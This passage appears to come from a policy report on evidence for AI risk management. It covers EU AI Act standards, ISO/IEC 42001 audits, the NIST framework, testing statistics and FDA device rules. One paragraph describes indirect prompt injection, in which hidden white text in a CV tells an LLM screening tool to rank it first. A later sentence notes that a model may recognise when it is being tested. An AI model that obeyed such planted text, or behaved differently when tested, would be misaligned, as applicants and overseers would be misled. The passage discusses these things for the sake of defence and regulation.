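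These projects began two days after the high-risk duties were originally due to take effect. Without the postponement, providers would have had to declare an appropriate level of accuracy before the committee had published even a draft of the separate standard.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026; German enquiry closed in November |
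| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft of May 2026, sent to enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026; no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026; no draft listed |

The cybersecurity draft is much further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, addresses attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or extracting confidential information from the model. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control most types of these attacks.

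One attack the draft defines is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the system will later process. For example, a job applicant could add white text to a CV telling a screening tool built on a language model to rank the CV first. To test for this, the provider has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. Someone who can study the model's weights may find a trick that an ordinary applicant would not, so the same tool could pass a test that assumes an ordinary applicant and fail one that assumes access to the weights. The draft includes a clause on these assumptions.

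According to its scope section, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but that section contains no numeric threshold or statistical method. The later clause on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as the clauses before and after it, which leaves little room for separate limits for each type of attack. The introduction rules out guarantees against all possible attacks. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical file.

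Caution about numbers is reasonable here because a confidence bound relies on random sampling, but an attacker looks for the cases that work. If the tool resists 999 of 1,000 hidden instructions, any applicant who learns the one that works can use it.

### Should general standards set limits?

Robustness means that a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings vary. Measuring it requires choosing which variations to test, how large to make them, which metric to record and how much deterioration to allow. A standard for all sectors can require providers to make and document these choices, but the providers then decide which tests, metrics and thresholds to use.

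Suppose two companies sell CV-screening tools. One adds spelling mistakes to its test CVs and allows the tool's decision to change in 2% of cases. The other rearranges the layout and allows changes in 15% of cases. Both could follow a standard that only requires them to document their choices, but nobody could compare their results. Both might also overlook the variation that matters most, as happened with the Honda CR-V and reflective clothing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have a similar worry about accuracy.

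The presumption of conformity makes this more serious. Without a standard, the second company has to defend its 15%, but if it can show it followed a cited standard, an authority has to prove that 15% is too much. Applicants could therefore have less protection under a vague standard than under none. Such a standard would also fit poorly with the Commission's checklist, which is supposed to exclude arbitrary choices.

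On the other hand, robustness is as hard as accuracy to reduce to a single figure. A tumour detector that changed its answer on 2% of slightly blurred scans could lead to deaths, while an exam grader that shifted 2% of marks by a single point might be tolerable if a teacher reviewed the borderline cases. On this view, limits belong in standards for particular products, written by people who know the consequences of failure in each case. The draft on risk management leaves room for this by noting that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems.

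The argument for leaving limits to sector standards is convincing for medical devices, where product standards already exist. It is less convincing for hiring or education, because the Commission's request covers ten topics, such as logging and data quality, but no specific sectors. Until someone writes standards for those sectors, providers will in practice set the limits themselves.

Even without setting thresholds themselves, general standards could require providers to record the threshold and its date before testing, to test enough people in each group, and to compare the upper confidence bound, rather than the observed rate, with the threshold. Under the last rule, the CV-screening tool would fail, because its result for applicants with career breaks met the 35% threshold only on the observed rate. If the company tested 400 of these applicants instead of 200 and the tool still missed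 30%, the upper bound would fall below 35% and the tool would pass. The rule would work equally well for a tumour detector with a 1% threshold.

For such methods, the committee could draw on international standards, which CEN can adopt. BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026) is a draft of an international standard on statistical methods.

### Who writes the standards

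Because so much is left to the committee, its membership matters. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any experts who are consultants, and the meeting minutes.

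Euronews (2025) reported that the group had counted 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of members, while civil society made up 9%. The Commission points to a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" accounted for more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure, because the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

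The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central role in writing the standards, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good argument for having them design a test for corrupted training data, but a weaker one for having them decide how much risk job applicants should bear, because engineers have no special authority on that question. The draft on risk management avoids having the companies on the committee decide this for everyone, but only by letting each provider decide for itself.

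Access to the text is also in dispute. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, which now includes EN 18286. It refuses to disclose drafts and minutes because it says this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone may comment on a draft during the enquiry, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) offers prEN 18228 from €173.40. Under this approach, free access begins only at citation, when providers can already rely on the standard and it is too late to influence that version.

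The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still urged the Commission to press these bodies for more transparent procedures, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request two days later. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission or the standards bodies. The Commission does have some leverage over CEN and CENELEC, because it helps fund their work, and its request for the standards already obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small companies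 and civil society.

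## Process evidence: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Developers who do not want to wait for the European standards can already follow two voluntary documents, both published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which does not certify companies against it. Both documents deal mainly with how an organisation works, so most of the evidence developers produce by following them is process evidence.

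### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI *management system*, the same kind of documented policies and procedures that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires for quality. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, in the same order as in ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company already certified to either of those standards can reuse much of its paperwork.

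Suppose the company with the CV-screening tool wants a certificate. Under clause 4, it decides which products and teams the management system covers. Under clause 5, its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 takes the longest, because the company must set its own risk criteria, assess its risks against them, decide how to treat each one, and set objectives. Clause 7 covers staff competence, resources and documents, and clause 8 requires the company to carry out what it planned. Clause 9 covers performance evaluation, under which *Information technology*, iTeh Standards' summary of the standard, lists monitoring, measurement, internal audit and management review. Clause 10 requires the company to correct failures and keep improving.

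The standard also lists *controls*, specific measures for treating risks, in its Annex A. Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives, which range from data and the system's life cycle to relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and which criteria it uses. The organisation chooses the limit itself, as under Article 9 of the EU AI Act.

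A company can exclude some Annex A controls, but it must produce a *statement of applicability* that lists the controls and justifies including or excluding each one. A firm that only uses other companies' models might reasonably exclude some controls on development. The CV-screening company trains its own model, so it could hardly exclude the control on data quality. Matt Davies, product chief at the compliance software firm SureCloud, says in the firm's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that companies often pair a strong AI policy with a statement that marks half of the annex "not applicable" without supporting evidence.

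Clause 6 also requires an *AI system impact assessment*. The risk assessment can focus on threats to the company's objectives, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society, so it would have to consider applicants who lose a job opportunity and never find out why. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, what to include, and how to record and approve it, but it contains no requirements that an auditor could certify against.

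The impact assessment is probably the most useful document in the whole system for an outsider who wants to know what the company considered, but it sets no limit on harm. A company can complete one by writing that "some applicants with career breaks will be wrongly rejected", naming the affected group and having a manager accept the risk.

### How a certification audit works

The company hires a certification body, a private firm that audits organisations against standards. A national accreditation body may have checked that firm's competence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for such audits and applies to certificates for quality and environmental management as well as AI.

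The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, check the scope and judge whether the company is ready. According to SureCloud's Davies, they look first at the statement of applicability. In stage 2 they check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch work being done and follow individual cases through the records. For the CV-screening tool, an auditor might choose one release and ask for its risk assessment, its test report, the name of the person who approved the release and proof that this person had the authority to approve it.

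Auditors look at a sample because they have only a few days. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, 4 of them without an impact assessment, and the auditor picks 5 at random. The sample has about a 57% chance of missing all 4. An experienced auditor would choose the riskier systems first and do better than chance, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that sampling cannot guarantee full conformity.

A *nonconformity* is a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One unsigned impact assessment would normally be a minor nonconformity, while never having held an internal audit would be a major one. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can also add up to a major one if they indicate a systematic failure. The certification body can issue the certificate only after verifying that the company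 has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors make surveillance visits at least once a calendar year, with the first no more than 12 months after the certification decision. These shorter visits cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes, and progress on earlier nonconformities, but need not cover the whole management system again. A developer that releases a retrained model every month will release about a dozen versions between visits, and the auditors may look closely at one or two of them.

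ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, so that they have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop or deploy AI (ISO, 2025). Without that competence, an auditor trained on factory quality systems could easily accept a worthless test report. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), explains that it includes criteria for auditors' competence because this is a new certification market. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement by the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI creates particular difficulties for auditors. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide which certification bodies to approve.

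Better-trained auditors should catch more problems, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data. But they still audit a management system and have no duty to run the model on cases of their own. The company also chooses and pays the certification body, as a provider normally does with a notified body under the EU AI Act. To limit the conflict of interest, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from selling management-system consultancy, but it does not change who chooses and pays them.

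### A valid certificate and a poor model

Suppose the CV-screening company decides that its tool may reject at most 25% of suitable applicants overall and 65% in any one group. The tool rejects 20% overall and 60% of those with career breaks. The impact assessment records the difference, a named manager accepts it, and the company schedules a review for the following year. An auditor could ask how the company chose 65%, and might record a nonconformity if nobody could explain it. But if the company answers that its customers value speed and that recruiters can reconsider rejected applicants, the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to overrule it. The company then gets its certificate while the tool still rejects 60% of suitable applicants with career breaks.

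A company can also deceive its auditors. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certification body TÜV Rheinland assessed and approved its quality system. TÜV made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. The quality system the auditors examined was in good order, but nobody at TÜV had tested an implant.

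An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outsider checked, on a sample, that the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them by a written method, keeps records and follows up on failures. Many companies would have to change how they work to pass. Buyers should still read the scope on the certificate, because a company can certify a single department or product line and display the certificate on its home page.

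### The NIST framework: Govern, Map, Measure, Manage

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress instructed NIST to write the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes itself as voluntary and intended for organisations of any size in any sector. Its core is a list of outcomes, sorted into four functions.

*Govern* covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, roles, training and culture. One outcome is that the organisation has procedures to determine how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. *Map* establishes the context of a particular system: its purpose, its users, the people it could affect, and how likely and how large each impact is. *Measure* covers testing and tracking the risks that Map identified. *Manage* covers how the organisation responds to those risks,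 including deciding whether to go ahead with a system and having the means to switch it off.

The CV-screening company would produce much the same records under these functions as under ISO/IEC 42001. NIST has published a crosswalk that pairs the framework's outcomes with clauses in the final draft of the ISO standard. For example, it matches the outcome on risk tolerance to the ISO clauses on risk assessment and risk treatment. A company can therefore use one set of documents for both.

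The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Organisations should follow any limit set by law or industry guidelines, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exists. NIST also concedes that, while it remains unsettled how to specify tolerances, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

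Measure comes closest to requiring statistics. The introduction to the function recommends performance assessment with "associated measures of uncertainty", and myctrl.tools, an online catalogue of compliance controls, reproduces the outcomes themselves. The most relevant ones are these:

| Outcome | NIST's wording | What could meet it for the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured are properly documented" | A note that the company has no way to measure whether rejected applicants would have done well in the job |
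| Measure 2.1 | "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used" in testing are documented | A description of the 1,000 test applications and the miss rate |
| Measure 2.3 | Performance is "measured qualitatively or quantitatively" in conditions similar to deployment | Test results, or a written review by recruiters who tried the tool |
| Measure 2.5 | The system "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable" | Test results and an explanation of where they might not apply |

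Measure 2.5 has the most demanding wording. "Demonstrated" suggests that an assertion is not enough, and validity means that the system fulfils the requirements of its intended use. Elsewhere the framework recommends pairing every accuracy figure with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. A team that followed all this would produce something close to a proper statistical test, but Measure 2.3 allows a qualitative assessment instead, and none of the four outcomes sets a minimum sample size or a pass mark. According to NIST's commentary, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.3* reproduces, performance estimates are insufficient without a deeper understanding of the context in which people use the system.

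A developer that cannot measure its model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the intended goals, can satisfy Measure 1.1 just by documenting this. The record is still valuable because it prevents the developer from quietly dropping the subject. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

The provision on independence is similarly undemanding. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague from another team would be enough.

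### The Generative AI Profile and the pending revision

A *profile* applies the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confidently worded false statements, help with chemical or biological weapons, and leaks of personal data. It suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks, each tied to an outcome in the framework.

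Some of the actions make the vague outcomes more concrete. Under Measure 2.5, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, organisations should avoid extrapolating a system's performance or capabilities from narrow and unsystematic assessments. They should also verify the sources and citations in the system's outputs before deployment, and check where training and test data came from. The first action would rule out the common practice of declaring a model safe after trying a few dozen prompts, though it does not specify how many prompts would be enough.

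As of early December 2026, NIST had not replaced its 2023 framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Executive Summary* notes this instruction above the old text and says a revised version is in progress. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a concept note, released in April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST has meanwhile renamed the whole subject, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed in September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name.

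The deletions the Action Plan calls for concern which harms an organisation should consider, and would not by themselves change the kind of evidence it needs. They could still matter for the CV-screening tool, because if a future edition puts less emphasis on differences between groups, a company could follow it faithfully and never discover the problem with career breaks.

### NIST's newer guidance on testing

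Most of NIST's recent work on evidence is in separate documents about evaluation, where it has become considerably more specific. Many are still drafts, and all are voluntary.

In September 2025 NIST outlined a possible standard for documenting datasets and models in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). The agency left open which items should be required, recommended or informative, and asked how to include descriptions of testing.

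NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the intended readers are technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, though NIST also expects procurement specialists to benefit. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft says evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and record whether a benchmark measures that thing directly or only stands in for it. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft also warns that a model with internet access during a test might look up the answers.

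NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, explains why a correctly calculated confidence interval can still mislead. The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times and always gets the same 80 right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across that population, is less certain. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Rerunning the same questions cannot narrow this interval, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions were sampled. A developer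 that reported "80%, with no measurable error" would be right only about accuracy on those 100 questions.

NIST compared ways of calculating these intervals on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also tried *generalized linear mixed models*, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data. The method also shows differences that don't appear in an average. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks, but on one of them, logic problems, their answers were less consistent when the same question was repeated. In a hiring tool, lower consistency would make it more likely that an applicant who submits the same CV twice gets different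 answers.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) made a related point, drawing on research into how reliably AI agents behave. The international network of government AI institutes has only partly addressed agents. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) refers readers to NIST's draft and other protocols for testing agents that use tools or work through long tasks. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every practice in it and still have no guidance on whether the score was good enough.

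Two later NIST projects differ in who decides what to test. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, each organisation builds its assessment in four stages from its own objectives. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July, the agency grades models on data that it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will start with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers never see the questions, so they cannot train on them or choose the ones their models are good at. A result from this programme is therefore stronger evidence than the same score on a public benchmark, but the programme covers only a few areas so far.

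The latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. *Uplift* is how much access to a model changes what people can do.

### How voluntary documents gain legal force

Texas turned voluntary frameworks into a legal defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. Among other things, the act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would be an obvious candidate. The act also protects defendants who discover a violation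 through testing or feedback from others, whether or not they follow a framework.

The defence sensibly rewards companies for looking for their own violations. The meaning of "substantially complying" with the profile is less clear, because organisations choose which of the profile's suggestions to follow. A company that adopted 60 of the 200 or so actions could argue that these were the relevant ones. Because the defence refers to the most recent version of the profile, it also changes whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

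Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained a similar defence for companies that found and cured a violation while complying with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Unlike the Texas law, it also used the two documents as reference points for the risk management programme it required of deployers. Legislators have since revisited the act, first postponing it in 2025, so the 2024 text shows how such a defence can be built but is not a guide to the state's present law.

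ISO/IEC 42001 brings no comparable advantage under the EU AI Act, even in its 2026 European edition, because the Commission cited EN 18286 for quality management instead.

Contracts can make the documents binding without legislation. A bank that buys the CV-screening tool can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout the contract, so that letting it lapse is a breach. A public authority can make the certificate a condition of bidding. Checking a certificate takes minutes instead of the weeks needed to test a hiring tool, so buyers may be tempted to skip the test. A better contract would add a performance requirement, such as a maximum miss rate for each group on a sample of the bank's own applications, and give the bank the right to see the test report.

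### The case for process evidence

Process evidence has an advantage where systems change quickly. A test report describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. If the developer retrains the model, the report is out of date, but a procedure that requires a new test before every release still applies. NIST's framework similarly notes that risks that are latent early in a system's life can grow later, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in use.

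In June 2026 NIST (2026) also announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It presented the proof as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their systems. If no fixed set of protections can be final, a developer's ability to notice and repair failures becomes part of the evidence for safety. No single test of the model can measure that ability, because it belongs to the organisation.

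Records also make failures traceable. Suppose applicants complain that the CV-screening tool has begun to reject people who worked abroad. If the company logged each version, its training data, its test results and the person who approved it, an investigator may find within a day that the March release included a new dataset and that nobody repeated the test for foreign employers. Without those records, the investigator has only the model's millions of weights and employees' conflicting memories to work from. Traceability also helps before anything goes wrong, because people tend to be more careful about decisions recorded under their names.

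Numerical evidence can have the same faults that critics find in paperwork. NIST observes that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, and can miss differences between affected groups. According to a Quality Digest article on NIST's research, many modern AI evaluations also lack a precise statement of what they measured.

Process evidence still can't replace test results, because a procedure that requires a company to retest every release is useful only if a release could fail the test.

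### Whether certification improves outcomes

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so there has been little time for long-run studies of certified companies. Other management-system standards are decades old, and researchers have compared firms certified to them with similar uncertified firms.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that had not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. This is decent evidence that certification goes along with good management, but weak evidence that it makes workplaces safer, which is unsurprising because ISO 9001 is about quality.

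A standard that targets safety directly seems to do better. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard, in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024). They combined certification data with US injury records to separate two effects. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and certification then reduced illness and injury cases by about 20%. Because of the first effect, a certificate is evidence of a safer workplace even if the audit changed nothing. The second suggests that the audit, or the preparation for it, also improved safety.

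How much an audit achieves depends heavily on who pays for it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

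The random assignment and central pool used in Gujarat would be fairly easy to copy for AI management systems, but repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector could take a reading from a plant's chimney and compare it with a legal pollution limit, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor starts from limits that the company chose. The OHSAS result applies imperfectly to AI for a similar reason. Researchers could count workplace injuries because American employers have to record them, but nobody keeps a register of suitable applicants whom a hiring tool rejected.

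## Statistical evidence: medical devices, hiring tools and bank models

Rules and guidance for medical devices, hiring tools and bank models all call for figures on how a system performs. The conclusions these figures support depend on the number and source of the test cases. A short calculation gives the minimum number of cases needed to support a claim about a failure rate.

### How many tests a failure rate takes

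Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and a tester tries n cases independently, so that one result has no bearing on the next. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system fails at rate p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5% when p = 0.001. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests with no failures. A system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. When n is large, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures is close to 3/n, which statisticians call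 the rule of three.

If one test fails, supporting the same claim takes many more tests. The chance of at most one failure is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and setting that to 0.05 gives about 4,740 tests.

| Failures seen | Tests to bound the rate at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |

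A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 test cases with no failures. If a developer tests 14 versions with this failure rate, each on 2,995 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A rule that requires a test with no failures therefore also needs to cover repeat attempts.

Good systems can also fail the clean-run test. A system that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. A larger test that allows a few failures gives such systems a better chance of passing but costs more. For very rare failures, no affordable number of tests is enough. Confirming aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

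### Estimating a rate

Testers often want to know what the failure rate is, give or take a margin, rather than whether it lies below a limit. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a number of tests that is sufficient whatever the true rate. If p̂ is the observed rate and t the margin, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.05. This gives n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4, so 18,445 tests are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

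Because the inequality holds for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1, it requires far more tests than necessary when failures are rare. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 after a run with no failures, the one-sided version requires about 1.5 million tests, while the exact calculation requires 2,995.

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a braking system correctly handles 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 drives. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If the system handles either all or none of the images from a drive correctly, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. More tests of the same kind do not help when use differs from testing, as with the Honda CR-V and reflective clothing, or when a model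 can recognise that it is being tested.

### Medical devices: a trial against fixed endpoints

US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective. Except for low-risk devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally decides before sale whether the manufacturer has provided it. Under FDA regulations, the manufacturer must show with "valid scientific evidence" that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, though the law sets no minimum accuracy. Such evidence includes controlled trials, some weaker studies and well-documented case histories, but not isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

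How much evidence the FDA expects depends on the device's route to market. The riskiest devices need full approval, based on evidence about the device itself. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Most AI devices use a third route, 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device is judged against the older one, so the standard is low if the older device is weak.

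IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in April 2018, was tested against a limit fixed in advance. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and, without a specialist looking at the image, tells a clinic whether to refer the patient. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary staff took the photographs, and the trial compared the software's answers with those of an expert reading centre that had better images.

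The endpoints were 85% for *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and 82.5% for *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the software clears. Among the 819 patients with usable results, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), both above the endpoints.

For specificity, the whole interval lies above the endpoint. For sensitivity, the lower bound is more than three points below the 85% endpoint, so the result would have failed a rule that required the lower bound to reach 85%. Only about 200 of the patients had the disease. At the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease to raise the lower bound to 85%.

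The authorisation was not necessarily a mistake. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. Many people with diabetes never get an eye examination, and a sensitivity of 82% could be a large improvement for them. An agency with no stake in sales also reviewed both the endpoints and the results, whereas the hiring company's 25% limit had no such review.

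### What the FDA expects of AI devices now

The FDA set out its general approach in January 2025 in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from development data, report uncertainty along with performance, and break down results by relevant patient groups. It also includes an example of a *model card*, a short public summary of what a model does and how well. The guidance would not be binding even in final form, and a manufacturer may propose other evidence.

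Nearly two years later, the text is still a draft. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Guidance on updates is more developed. Manufacturers often want to retrain their models on new data after a trial. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get planned changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, how each will be made and tested, and their effect on benefits and risks. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

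For an eye-screening device, a plan might allow retraining for a new camera if sensitivity stays above 85% on 1,000 fresh images from patients with the disease. The FDA would review that limit before the test, so the manufacturer couldn't set it to fit the results. The manufacturer would then run the test itself, so the agency's control over the update depends on how precisely the plan defines the test images and the method of analysis. If the manufacturer may retrain and retest every week, the plan should also address repeated attempts, for the same reason as in the 14-version example.

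Generative AI fits this approach less well because a chatbot that discusses symptoms can give a partly correct answer, or a different answer each time, whereas a retinal scan either shows the disease or does not. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper outlines a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026), the FDA would expect more of devices with greater clinical significance and autonomy.

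Medical exams work partly because a person who can answer hard questions about the heart usually has a lot of other knowledge and ordinary judgment. A model may pass the same exam without that knowledge or judgment, so its benchmark score could be a poorer guide than a person's score to how it handles a case the exam left out. The second stage of the assessment is meant to address this, but its value will depend on how many patients it involves and how closely they resemble later users.

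Manufacturers also often build on another company's general model, which that company may change. The discussion paper therefore raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the finished device. Its 26 questions include some on AI agents and on master files, through which the developer of a general model could give the FDA information that device manufacturers then rely on. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

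### Hiring tools: a published number

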